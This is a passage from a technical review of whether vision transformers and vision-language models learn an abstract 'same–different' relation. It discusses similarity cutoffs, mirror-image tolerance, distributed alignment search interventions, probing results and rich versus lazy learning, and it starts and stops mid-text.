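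The rectangles in the example show a different failure, in which the two ranges overlap almost completely and no cutoff works well. If the values are spread evenly within each range, the AUC is about 0.65. The real rectangles and straight lines resemble this case, with AUCs only slightly above chance. The AUC for connected squares was exactly at chance. Since a low cutoff cannot reduce the AUC, the main problem for these three sets must be the scores themselves, which barely reflect the difference between the objects. The cutoff explanation works best for connected circles, where the AUC was well above chance although the network almost always answered "same".

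Tartaglini and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned network fails on sets whose objects it represents as similar. They placed single objects in otherwise empty images, up to 1,000 per set, and averaged the similarity between the network's embeddings of different objects. The network did well on the wider-line polygons but had trouble with all five sets that had a higher average similarity (lines, connected squares, straight lines, rectangles and connected circles). Among the sets with a lower average, it had trouble only with arrows.

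The separation is neat, but the dividing line was chosen after the results were known, and several of the five difficult sets contain similar objects. The measurement is also indirect, because the network judges a pair by producing one embedding of an image that contains both objects, rather than by comparing two embeddings. The results are consistent with a similarity cutoff but do not show that the network computes one.

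### Mirror images

In three of the five difficult sets, the objects in a "different" pair are mirror images of each other. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested the squiggle-trained CLIP ViTs on new versions of three of their own sets. The "same" pairs were unchanged, but each "different" pair was now an object and its left–right reflection. They left out the colored shapes because many of them are symmetric.

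The last column of the table follows from the published figures. If half of the images are "same", the share of "different" pairs that a network accepts as "same" is $p - a + \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is its overall share of "same" answers and $a$ is its accuracy. For characters, this is $0.984 - 0.516 + 0.5 = 0.968$. The published figures are medians over five runs, so the results are approximate.

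| Objects | Accuracy with unrelated "different" pairs | Accuracy with mirrored "different" pairs | Mirrored pairs accepted as "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 77.1% | 46% |
| Characters | 97.7% | 51.6% | 97% |
| Photographs | 96.7% | 51.8% | 96% |

The network almost always treated a mirrored character or photograph as the same object as the original, though its training images contained no mirrored pairs. It did this less often with squiggles, the objects it had trained on. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the tolerance may come from pretraining, if the network processed photographs in both original and flipped forms.

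They read the result as strong evidence for a rule that ignores reflection. A general tolerance for close resemblance would also explain much of it, because a mirrored character has the same size, amount of ink and strokes as the original. One could separate the two explanations by turning the objects upside down, or by altering them in another way that changes the embedding about as much as a reflection does. If the network rejected those pairs but accepted the mirrored ones, the tolerance would be specific to left–right reflection.

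On the lines, the AUC was below 0.5, so mirrored pairs tended to get higher "same" scores than exact copies. Neither explanation fully accounts for this, because a network insensitive to reflection would score both kinds about equally, and one that measured resemblance should score the copies higher.

### Is a tolerant match a shortcut?

The strongest reason to call the similarity cutoff a shortcut is that it depends on how much the training objects resembled one another, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "same". The network applies the exact-match rule correctly to irregular polygons but accepts nearly every pair of rectangles as the same. This behavior fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut and lacks the consistency that a relational representation would have across shapes.

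However, a network needs some tolerance to judge realistic pictures. A rule requiring identical pixels would have rejected every "same" pair in the photorealistic test. The training images also left the meaning of "same" partly open, because they never paired an object with a larger copy or a mirror image of itself.

Some of the mistakes would be correct under the looser definitions of "same" in the SVRT. Two straight lines of different lengths match if resizing is allowed, as in problem 19. The pairs in the lines, connected squares and connected circles sets match if reflection is allowed, as in problem 20. If both were allowed, the network would still be wrong on only one of the five difficult sets, the rectangles.

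Tolerance in itself therefore seems legitimate, but a tolerance that doesn't adapt to the objects being compared is harder to defend. The six people tested by Baker and colleagues learned from rounded shapes and then judged rectangles about as accurately, although rectangles differ from one another in far fewer ways. The CLIP ViT can apparently compare objects in a general way, but only down to a certain level of detail, so its answers are better described as "similar enough" than as "same".

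Nearly all of the network's errors were false "same" answers. Tartaglini and colleagues connect this to Hochmann's argument that children and animals can pass many same–different tests with a concept of "same" and no concept of "different". A lenient similarity cutoff would produce the same pattern of errors, so the pattern is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Resemblance can also make it harder for a network to represent two objects as separate. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tested the network DINOv2-Large on a picture of two identical red cars and a red boat. For pairs of image patches, the researchers computed a score for whether both patches belonged to the same object. Before layer 12, the score was correctly near 0 for patches from different objects. In later layers, the network grouped the patches of each object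 better but lost the distinction between the two cars. This result comes from a single picture, and the network was not doing a same–different task. Still, to judge "same" correctly, a network has to encode both that there are two objects and that they match.

### Object size, ink and symmetry

Networks might also compare something simpler than shape, such as size or the amount of ink. None of these studies tests that directly, for example by pairing different shapes of equal size and ink, but some of the designs limit how much such a cue could help.

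Baker and colleagues gave each shape one of ten random sizes, between 20% and 30% of the image's width, so matching shapes were no more likely to be equal in size than different ones. AlexNet's 82.2% on the training shapes is therefore unlikely to come from comparing size or the amount of ink. Tartaglini and colleagues scaled all their objects to 64 by 64 pixels, which rules out size as a cue but not the amount of ink, since one squiggle can have a longer line than another.

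The straight lines give indirect evidence about whether the network relies on the amount of ink. A longer line contains more ink, yet the squiggle-trained CLIP ViT judged nearly every pair to be the same. Either the network does not rely on ink or the differences were too small to matter. The mirror test can't show which is true, because reflecting a shape doesn't change how much ink it contains.

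A network could also use the total ink in the image without separating the objects. Suppose the ink in one object has variance $\sigma^2$. The total then has variance $4\sigma^2$ for two identical objects and $2\sigma^2$ for two unrelated ones. The average total is equal in both cases, but very high and very low totals are more common among "same" images. If the amounts are normally distributed, the best rule based on the total alone is right about 58% of the time. Total ink could therefore explain a score slightly above chance, but not the high scores.

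An object and its mirror image form a symmetric picture only when they lie at the same height. Random placement makes this rare, so the symmetry of the whole picture is unlikely to explain why a network accepts mirror images as "same". It is an open question whether networks treat symmetric objects differently from asymmetric ones.

### Matching by name

Vision–language models, which take images and text and reply in text, can also match two objects by naming both and comparing the names. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested this with open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The model receives one image with a marked reference object and another with four options, and has to pick the option that matches. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

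In one version, the objects were either ten common shapes, such as a star or a circle, or nameless squiggles. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step in text. The researchers also compared the model's internal states for the reference with those for each option and picked the closest option, without using the model's answer. The last column gives the result for the best layer.

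| Model | Objects | Direct answer | After reasoning in text | Closest internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | Common shapes | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | Squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | Common shapes | 72.7% | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | Squiggles | 40.2% | 42.9% | 89.3% |

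Reasoning in text lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy on squiggles by 19 points. In one published example, the 2B model describes a squiggle's "roof-like" top, attributes the same feature to the wrong option and picks it. The internal states contained enough information for much higher accuracy.

Faces gave a similar result. When it answered directly, the 8B Qwen model matched 83.9% of the celebrities it could name and 65.7% of unknown, computer-generated people. All the faces were of East Asian men, so that the models could not use sex or ethnicity as a cue.

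However, nameable things may be easier to tell apart. A star and a circle have less in common than two tangled squiggles, and the internal comparison also did better on common shapes and familiar faces. The gap between named and unnamed objects therefore overstates the effect of names.

Shahgir and colleagues partly avoided this problem by keeping the squiggles and teaching two small models an arbitrary name for each one. The training used single images and no matching between images. The 2B Qwen model's accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with human first names and 62.8% with random strings. The 4B Gemma model's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 50.5%, 41.0% and 65.1% with the same three kinds of name. After this training, the Qwen model labeled the reference squiggle "brick" in its written reasoning and chose the option with the same label.

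Learning the names also made the squiggles easier to distinguish in the models' internal states, so part of the gain may have come from better vision. But the model compares names, at least when it writes out its reasoning. Comparing names would be a shortcut even if every answer were correct, because it cannot work for an object without a name or distinguish two objects with the same name.

The models could also learn to match shapes without relying on names. After training on 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles, the 2B Qwen model matched 98.7% of new squiggles and 99.4% of small mazes, a kind of shape it had not been trained on. Its accuracy fell to 61.4% on the most complex squiggles and 62.8% on the largest mazes. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that it had learned to compare shapes visually.

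Like match-to-sample, though, picking one of four options requires no cutoff for how close a match must be. The gain was smaller on a test without options, in which the model described the differences between two nearly identical scenes and another language model rated the descriptions from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.1 after the squiggle training.

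## What do probes and interventions show inside the networks?

The squiggle-trained vision transformer behaved as if it applied a similarity cutoff, but its scores are not enough to determine whether it represents "same" anywhere before its final output. In 2024, Lepori and colleagues looked for such a representation in vision transformers they had fine-tuned on simpler images.

### Objects that fit the patches

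A ViT keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image and updates these lists at each layer. If an object covered parts of several patches, it would be hard to tell which numbers belong to it. Lepori and colleagues therefore placed each object within exactly four patches, or within a single patch for a network with larger patches. They shifted the objects randomly by a few pixels inside those boundaries to make the task harder.

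Each of the 256 objects combines one of 16 shapes with one of 16 colors. Two objects are the "same" if they match in both shape and color. A "different" pair may differ in only shape or only color. The program adds noise to the color of every pixel, so two red stars are never exact copies, and a network cannot succeed by comparing one pixel from each object.

With 16 colors, a rule that compared only color would be right on about 97% of a balanced set. The CLIP-pretrained ViT scored 99.3% on new images, close enough that it is worth checking what the network compares.

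In the harder task, the model judges whether two pairs show the same relation. One pair lies in the top left corner and the other elsewhere. The CLIP ViT scored 98.3%, again on new images of familiar objects.

### From within objects to between them

Patches exchange information through attention heads, and each layer of these networks has 12. Each head determines how much a patch draws from every other patch. Lepori and colleagues ran 1,000 images through the network and measured how much of an object's attention in each head went outside that object, as a share of the total.

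In the CLIP ViT, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, most heads in the first six layers attended within objects. This within-object attention peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6, where the network switched rather abruptly to heads that attend over longer distances. On the two-pair task, attention within each pair peaked at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaked later. A person writing a program for the task might likewise describe each object first, then compare the objects in each pair, then compare the results.

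*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention maps can generate plausible hypotheses, but that interventions are needed to establish which components drive the output. An attention head may move information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

### Copying a color from another image

The main intervention uses distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the part of an internal state that carries one property. "Distributed" means that the property can be spread over many numbers that also carry other information.

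An invented state with two numbers shows why this matters. Let orange be 2 and brown 5, and let a cross be 1 and a star 3. Suppose the network stores an object as

$$(\text{color} - \text{shape},\ \text{color} + \text{shape}).$$

An orange cross (color 2, shape 1) is then $(1, 3)$, and a brown star (color 5, shape 3) is $(2, 8)$. Half the sum of the two numbers is the color, and half their difference is the shape. Copying the second number from the star to the cross gives $(1, 8)$, which has a color of 4.5 and a shape of 3.5, and no such object exists. If an experimenter instead changes the half-sum from 2 to 5 and leaves the half-difference at 1, the state becomes $(4, 6)$, which is a brown cross.

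In a real network nobody knows the right coordinates in advance, so DAS has to learn them. For example, the base image might contain an orange cross and a brown cross, and the network correctly classifies it as "different". The source image contains another brown object. The procedure at a given layer is as follows.

1. Run the network on the source image and record the state $h_s$ of the brown object.
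2. Run it on the base image as far as the same layer, which gives the state $h_b$ of the orange cross.
3. Rotate both states into new coordinates with a matrix $R$.
4. Replace some coordinates of the orange cross with those of the brown object. A mask $m$, a list of zeros and ones, determines which.
5. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.

The edited state is

$$h' = R^{-1}\left[m \odot R h_s + (1-m) \odot R h_b\right],$$

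where $\odot$ multiplies the lists number by number. If the chosen coordinates carry color and nothing else, the network now has two brown crosses to compare and should answer "same".

An optimizer adjusts $R$ and $m$ so that as many of these edits as possible have the intended effect, while the network's weights stay fixed. Earlier versions of DAS needed a manual search for the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a learned mask. Lepori and colleagues learned a separate $R$ and $m$ for each property and layer, then tested each pair on images that had not been used to train the pair or the network.

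The source images are chosen so that an edit cannot succeed by copying the source's answer. In the example, the source is itself a "different" image, so copying its answer would leave the base image "different". Only a transfer of color can turn it into "same". Other edits have to turn a "same" image into a "different" one, and their source is a "same" image.

In the early layers of the CLIP ViT, the search found separate subspaces (sets of directions in the internal state) for color and shape. Copying one property changed the answer as predicted without disturbing the other property. Shape edits worked as well as color edits, so the network was not relying on color alone, at least for these objects. From layer 5 onward, the same edits did no better than chance. By then the network had apparently extracted the relevant information from the objects' own patches.

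As a control, Lepori and colleagues also copied from the wrong object in the source image, one that was not brown. These edits succeeded no more often than expected by chance.

The study's appendix explains that the two-pair version has a weaker design. In that version, the source image sometimes has the opposite answer from the base image, so copying the source's answer would succeed about half the time. This may be why the success rate on that task stayed near 50% in the deeper layers, and such a score should not count as evidence that the network still uses color or shape there.

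### Can DAS find something the network does not use?

DAS had already succeeded on a similar problem. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) tested it on a small network that judged whether two pairs of random vectors had the same relation. According to the method's developers, the network carried out the obvious step-by-step computation, but in states that could not be identified by examining any single neuron.

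*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises the best-known objection, which is that an optimizer searching for any direction with the desired effect may find one that activates a pathway the network never uses. In that case, the edit copies real information and changes the output, but the connection between the two exists only because of the edit.

A toy network from this debate makes the problem concrete. It turns an input $x$ into three internal numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$, and it always comes from the third number. Now take a base input of 1, with the state $(1, 0, 1)$, and a source input of 5, with the state $(5, 0, 5)$. Patch along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. Their sum is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the edit adds 2 to each and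 produces $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is

$$2 \times 2 + 1 = 5,$$

exactly as if the input had been 5. But the third number, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The edit has read the first number, which the output ignores, and written to the second, which is normally always zero.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such cases as facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. They also object to the critics' test, which removes from a direction whatever the next weights ignore and checks whether the rest still works. When they apply this test to the third number, which plainly determines the output, the output rises only to 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct explanation would fail the test.

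That counterexample is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues mention that the critics' code rescales the remaining direction to length 1, and they expect this to make the discrepancy larger. Rescaling has the opposite effect, because it makes the output exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, so a network this small cannot show whether the test separates good explanations from bad ones.

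Wu and colleagues' point about the evidence from real networks seems stronger. In one of the critics' experiments with the language model GPT-2, edits at the disputed locations produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model was right 91.6% of the time on the task. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found nothing at those locations. The critics had used a different measure, which tracks how far an edit shifts the output toward the intended answer, and a shift can be large without changing the answer.

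The dispute casts less doubt on the same–different results than it might. Lepori and colleagues applied DAS to the residual stream, the running total that every layer takes as input and adds to, and Makelov and colleagues themselves argue that edits there are less prone to the problem. Lepori and colleagues also ran the same search on ViTs with weaker pretraining or none, and found less separation of color and shape. If the method could find color and shape subspaces in anything, it should have found them equally well in every network.

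In a later critique, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, the search can match any network to any algorithm if it may use arbitrarily complicated transformations instead of rotations. When they reran the original experiment with pairs of vectors, complicated transformations reached more than 80% success even on untrained networks with random weights. Restricting the search to linear transformations such as rotations avoids this problem, so the proof does not undermine the same–different results, but those results do rest on an assumption about how networks encode information. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out a related assumption, that different properties occupy parts of the state that do not overlap.

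### Colors and shapes that no object has

If the network stores familiar objects and looks up the answer, it should fail on objects with a color or shape it has never represented. Lepori and colleagues tested this by writing invented vectors into the subspaces that DAS had found. To create a "same" pair, they gave the same invented color vector to two objects that differed only in color. To create a "different" pair, they gave two different invented color vectors to two matching objects. They repeated the test with shape.

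| How they made the invented vector | How well the comparison worked |
|---|---|
| Adding the vectors of two familiar objects | Well, in the early layers |
| Averaging the vectors of two familiar objects | Partly |
| Drawing each number separately from its usual range | Little |
| Drawing each number from a standard normal distribution | Not at all |

The edits worked best at layers 2 and 3, just before the objects' own descriptions stopped mattering. A table of stored objects can't easily explain why the sums worked, because no object in training had such a vector. So the network must have a more general way of comparing colors and shapes. But this comparison is not fully abstract, since it does not simply check whether any two given vectors match.

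The failures have more than one possible cause. Sampling each number in a vector separately destroys whatever pattern the numbers normally form together, so the later layers may be unable to process the result as a color. Unfamiliar drawing styles raise the same ambiguity. The procedure also differed in the ViT with four patches per object, where a sum or an average had a separate vector for each patch, but a sampled or random vector was the same for all four. That difference probably doesn't explain the failures, because the ViT with one patch per object gave broadly similar results.

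The gap between sums and averages is odd because the average of two vectors is exactly half their sum, so the two point in the same direction and differ only in length. A comparison that depended only on the angle between two color vectors would treat sums and averages alike. The network may instead judge how far apart the vectors are. If familiar vectors vary independently around a common center, two different sums are typically about 1.4 times as far apart as two familiar vectors, and two different averages are about 0.7 times as far apart. A comparison that counts nearby vectors as the same would then mistake different averages for a match more often. This is a guess, and it cannot explain all the results, because vectors drawn number by number lie about as far apart as familiar ones and still worked poorly.

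### "Same" stays readable after it stops mattering

For the two-pair task, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on the states of the patches in a pair. Each probe computes one score for "same" and one for "different". Each score corresponds to a direction in the internal state, which the researchers could add to a pair's patches to intervene on the network.

In the CLIP ViT, adding a direction reliably flipped a pair's judgment only at layer 5, although the probe could still read the relation in deeper layers. This could happen if a network writes +1 for each matching pair and −1 for each mismatched one. Suppose the next layer multiplies the values for two pairs and stores the product, which is the answer, in another patch. If nothing erases an original +1, a probe can still find it many layers later, but changing it to −1 there has no effect because the network has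 already done the multiplication.

There is some evidence for a version of this in the CLIP ViT. From about layer 4, objects attend more and more to a set of background patches, and after layer 6 these patches receive nearly all the attention that objects direct outside themselves. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the processing may have moved to these patches, which would then act as storage. The intervention might also have failed because the network keeps several copies of the judgment, so that changing one is not enough, or because the added vector is too small to matter in deeper layers.

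The gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses also appears outside this task. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cites work on vision transformers that count objects, in which the two emerged at different depths.

The success at layer 5 is the best evidence in this literature for a relational representation. One direction represents "same" and another represents "different", whichever objects make up the pair, and changing the represented judgment changes the network's answer. This meets the definition of a relational representation, at least for the 256 objects in the experiment. But the directions encode only the outcome of the comparison, not how strict it was. A network with a lenient similarity cutoff could have the same directions and represent two slightly different rectangles as "same".

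### The same score with and without a "same" direction

Lepori and colleagues repeated these analyses on ViTs with other kinds of pretraining. DINO and its larger successor DINOv2 learn from images without labels or captions, and MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. All the networks in the table trained on all 256 objects. The photorealistic test uses the 16 three-dimensional objects that Tartaglini and colleagues had used, and the networks get no further training before it.

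| Pretraining | Pretraining images | One pair | Two pairs | Photorealistic test | Shift from within objects to between them | Adding the "same" or "different" direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | Clear | Works at layer 5 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | Fairly clear | Works very well |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | Loose | Works much less well |
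| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | None | Works much less well |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | None | Works much less well |
| None | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | None | – |

The MAE network got 93.4% on a task designed to require an intermediate judgment of sameness, yet adding a single direction to its activations did not reliably change that judgment. The network may represent "same" in a way that depends on the objects, or in a form that a linear probe cannot capture. Its accuracy alone would have suggested much the same ability as DINOv2's.

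DINOv2 had the internal structure, and the intervention worked at least as well as in the CLIP network. But DINOv2 performed at chance on the photorealistic images, even though its attention went through two stages on them. So a direction that controls the answer for small colored shapes doesn't guarantee that the network can compare a mug and a rubber duck. The network may represent the new objects poorly, or its comparison step may not work on those representations.

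Lepori and colleagues also trained networks on only 32 of the 256 objects, with each shape in two colors, and tested them on the missing combinations. Networks in which DAS separated color from shape more cleanly did better on these combinations and on entirely new shapes and colors. This correlation can't show that the separation caused the better performance, because it comes from only six networks, which also differ in how many images they had processed earlier.

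### Reading sameness from CLIP before any training

To test how much of this is already present before a network trains on the task, Tartaglini and colleagues froze two CLIP-pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on their image embeddings. The table shows the accuracy of these probes on new objects of the kind they were trained on, and the range of their accuracy on the other three kinds.

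| Objects the probe trained on | CLIP ViT, same kind | CLIP ViT, other kinds | CLIP ResNet-50, same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 81.9% | 51.1–55.8% | 62.4% |
| Characters | 94.4% | 50.0–58.5% | 72.7% |
| Colored shapes | 99.9% | 50.0–90.4% | 85.6% |
| Photographs | 100% | 50.0–70.6% | 85.6% |

The third column is evidence against the idea that CLIP's pretraining had already produced a representation of sameness, although the second column alone looks like proof that it had. A probe trained on squiggles scored 51.1% on characters, and one trained on characters scored 50.0% on squiggles, even though both sets require comparing outlines. Tartaglini and colleagues found this odd and inferred that the probes were picking up some other signal. The only substantial transfer was between colored shapes and photographs, where color and texture also distinguish "different" pairs.

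The researchers suggest elsewhere in the study that CLIP may have learned to separate matching from non-matching objects from captions with phrases like "two of". If that had produced a single direction for sameness, a probe trained on squiggles should have found it and worked on characters too. But these scores are accuracies, which could be low despite a shared direction if the probe's cutoff was misplaced.

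When all its weights were fine-tuned on squiggles, however, the CLIP ViT also did well on characters. A linear probe on the original embeddings did not have access to whatever general comparison the fine-tuned model could make. The embeddings may have held the information in another form, or it may have been in earlier layers that the probe did not read.

### Building the missing stages into a network

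The ViT trained from scratch, by contrast, has almost no heads that keep attention within an object. Trained on all 256 objects, it scored 80.5%, well below the 97% that a pure color comparison would achieve. Trained on only 32, it scored 76.5% on new images and 77.3% on the training images. It hadn't fitted even the training images, so memorization wasn't the problem in that case.

To test whether supplying the missing structure would help, Lepori and colleagues added penalties, called auxiliary losses, to the network's training on the 32 objects.

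The disentanglement loss acts on layer 3. One probe must read an object's shape from half of the numbers in the object's state, and another must read its color from the other half. The probes' errors also adjust the network, which pushes it to keep the two properties apart. The pipeline loss rewards some attention heads for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5 and from one object to the other in layers 6 and 7. On the two-pair task, it also rewards attention between the pairs in layers 8 and 9. It does not specify how the heads should use the information.

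| Task | Auxiliary losses | Training images | New images | New shape–color combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| One pair | Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| One pair | Pipeline | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Disentanglement | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Pipeline | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
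| Two pairs | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss was enough for one pair. The disentanglement loss might have helped only because its probes train on shape and color labels, which indicate the properties that matter. The pipeline loss uses only the objects' positions and did better on new combinations, so directing attention to the right places evidently helps the network learn the comparison.

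For two pairs, neither loss was enough. With the pipeline loss alone, accuracy on the training images rose to 66.1% but accuracy on new ones stayed at chance, which looks like memorization. Further runs with parts of the pipeline loss switched off show which of them the network needed. (In this second set of results, the network with every loss scored 91.4% on new images, not 94.1%, a discrepancy that the study does not explain.)

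| Losses on the two-pair task | New images |
|---|---|
| All | 91.4% |
| All except attention within objects | 87.7% |
| All except attention between pairs | 83.2% |
| All except attention within pairs | 49.9% |
| All except disentanglement | 50.1% |

The network could succeed without being encouraged to look within objects or between pairs, but it failed completely without encouragement to compare the two members of each pair, or without separate descriptions of shape and color. A plausible reason is that errors compound. The two-pair answer depends on two comparisons, and during training the network receives feedback only on whether they agree. If its judgments of single pairs are no better than guesses, it can learn little from that feedback. On the one-pair task, by contrast, even a rough comparison earns some credit.

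These results show that the two stages can help a small network learn, but some networks may not need them, since MAE and DINO did well on one pair without a clear shift in attention. Even with the trained-in structure, the small network scored only 77.4% on the two-pair task with new combinations of shape and color, while the CLIP ViT reached 98.3% after training on the same 32 objects.

### Few ablations

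Lepori and colleagues use "ablations" to mean the training runs that left out some of the losses. In the stricter sense, an ablation disables part of a trained network, such as the layer-6 heads that attend from one object to the other. A brief search found no study that had done this on a same–different network, and none from 2025 or 2026 that repeated the layer-5 intervention. The evidence from ablation is therefore very limited.

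The nearest example comes from a different task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) describes an experiment that removed attention heads one at a time from a ViT trained on spectrograms (images of sound or other signals). Removing a head from an early layer increased the network's error by about 0.11% on average, and removing one from a deeper layer, such as layer 6, increased it by about 0.34%. No single head mattered much, so if same–different networks are similar, an experimenter may have to disable several heads together before the network can no longer compare images.

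The effect of ablating neurons also depends on what replaces their values. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several replacements in language models and vision transformers, including zero, the neurons' average values, and values from other inputs. No method did the least damage in every model, and values from other inputs usually did the most. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from the disruption the replacement causes as well as from losing what the neurons contributed. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a component was unused, either. Makelov and colleagues mention evidence from language models that later components, normally inactive, can take over when an experimenter disables an earlier one.

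## Why does training lead to a shortcut?

A network that compares only colors, or accepts any close resemblance, has usually fitted its training images well but learned a different rule from the intended one. The architecture may be unable to express the intended relation, an easier cue may be enough to classify the training images, or the training procedure may favor the easier cue when both the cue and the relation would work. Two studies from March 2025 help separate these explanations because each kept the architecture and training data fixed and changed only how the network learned.

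### A task without pictures

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, by William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan, simplifies the task enough to analyze it mathematically. Each object is a "symbol", a vector of $d$ random numbers whose length is about 1. The researchers draw $L$ symbols before training and build every training pair from them, half "same" and half "different". Each test pair uses freshly drawn symbols, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing the training symbols.

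The network has a single hidden layer. Hidden unit $i$ multiplies the first symbol by one set of weights, $u_i$, and the second by another, $v_i$, then adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is

$$f(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{d}} \sum_i a_i \max(0,\ u_i \cdot z_1 + v_i \cdot z_2),$$

where $a_i$ determines how strongly the unit counts for or against "same". A positive output means "same".

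The number $\gamma$ controls what Tong and Pehlevan call learning richness. When $\gamma$ is tiny, learning is lazy. Dividing by $\gamma$ magnifies every change, so the network can fit its labels while its hidden features stay close to their random starting values. When $\gamma$ is near 1, learning is rich, and the network has to change its features substantially to fit the labels. Tong and Pehlevan used 0.00001 for the lazy case and 1 for the richest.

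### Comparing through tied weights

Four hidden units are enough for a rough comparison. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sums of the numbers in the two symbols. Two of the units apply the same weights to both symbols (all +1 or all −1), and together they compute $|s_1 + s_2|$. The other two apply opposite weights to the two symbols and compute $|s_1 - s_2|$. The network then outputs

$$f = |s_1 + s_2| - \rho\,|s_1 - s_2|,$$

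where $\rho$ is the weight of evidence against "same". For identical symbols the second term vanishes, so the answer is always "same". For sums of 3 and −1, the output is $2 - 4\rho$, which is negative for any $\rho$ above 0.5. But for sums of 3 and 2 it is $5 - \rho$, so the network wrongly outputs "same" unless $\rho$ is above 5. Over random "different" pairs, the chance of a correct answer is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, or 50% for $\rho = 1$ and 94% for $\rho = 10$.

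This network compares only one total per symbol, much as the simplest subtraction template compares only the amount of ink. A larger network can compare many totals, each computed with a different pattern of weights. Two unrelated symbols may have similar totals under one pattern but probably won't under every pattern, so a modest $\rho$ is enough.

Rich learning produces such weights because each training step adds training pairs to a unit's weights or subtracts them. A unit that counts toward "same" gains "same" pairs, which contribute an identical list of numbers to both halves of its weights. A unit that counts toward "different" loses the "same" pairs it responds to, until its two halves cancel on them. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the best weights have this tied form in a simplified network with infinitely many symbols. For the actual network they rely on a rougher argument, which predicts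 a test accuracy of

$$\frac{1 + \Phi(x)}{2}, \qquad x = \sqrt{\frac{2L(L-1)}{13(\pi-2)}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to about 91% with three training symbols, 97% with five and more than 99.9% with ten. The dimension $d$ does not appear in the formula, and in simulations the accuracy of the rich network didn't depend on it either.

With only two training symbols, the predicted accuracy is 75%. The network still develops tied weights, but it gives the evidence for and against "same" about equal weight (a measured ratio of 0.99, compared with 1.56 for 32 symbols). So tied weights alone are not enough, and the network also has to learn how much a difference should count.

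### How strict is the rich network?

Tong and Pehlevan call the rich network's behavior "conceptual", a term from research on animals, and its success with so few symbols is impressive. But the test pairs are either identical or unrelated, so they provide little evidence of how similar two inputs must be for the network to classify them as the same.

The formula for the output allows an estimate. Suppose the network compares many totals and its two kinds of unit respond equally strongly, as the study's own calculation assumes. It then outputs "same" whenever the cosine similarity of two symbols of equal length exceeds

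$$\frac{\rho^2 - 1}{\rho^2 + 1},$$

which is about 0.42 for the measured ratio of 1.56. Unrelated symbols of 512 numbers, the size used for that measurement, typically have a similarity within about 0.05 of zero, so this cutoff separates them from identical ones with ease. Two symbols that shared half of their numbers and were unrelated in the rest would have a similarity of about 0.5, and the network would call them the same.

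This prediction follows from the study's equations, but the simulations did not test it. If it holds, the rich network has a general way of comparing symbols but a lenient cutoff. A similarly lenient cutoff would explain why the squiggle-trained vision transformer accepted nearly all rectangles, since its training never included a pair that required a stricter one.

A second limit is that a network trained on five symbols compares new ones along roughly five directions, because it builds its weights out of the training symbols. It would treat two symbols as identical if they differed only in other directions. Random test symbols almost never differ this way, but natural images might, because real objects often differ in just a few respects.

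### Comparing by resemblance to training pairs

A lazy network cannot develop tied weights, because its features hardly move. In the limit of very lazy learning, its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training pairs,

$$f(x) = \sum_j b_j\,K(x, x_j),$$

where $x$ is the new pair, $x_j$ is a training pair, $K$ measures how much they overlap, and the weights $b_j$ come from training.

It may seem surprising that this could work for new symbols at all. It does because "same" pairs have slightly different statistics. The overlap of a new pair $(z_1, z_2)$ with a "same" training pair $(a, a)$ is $z_1 \cdot a + z_2 \cdot a$, and its overlap with a "different" training pair $(a, b)$ is $z_1 \cdot a + z_2 \cdot b$. Averaged over random training symbols, the squares of these overlaps are

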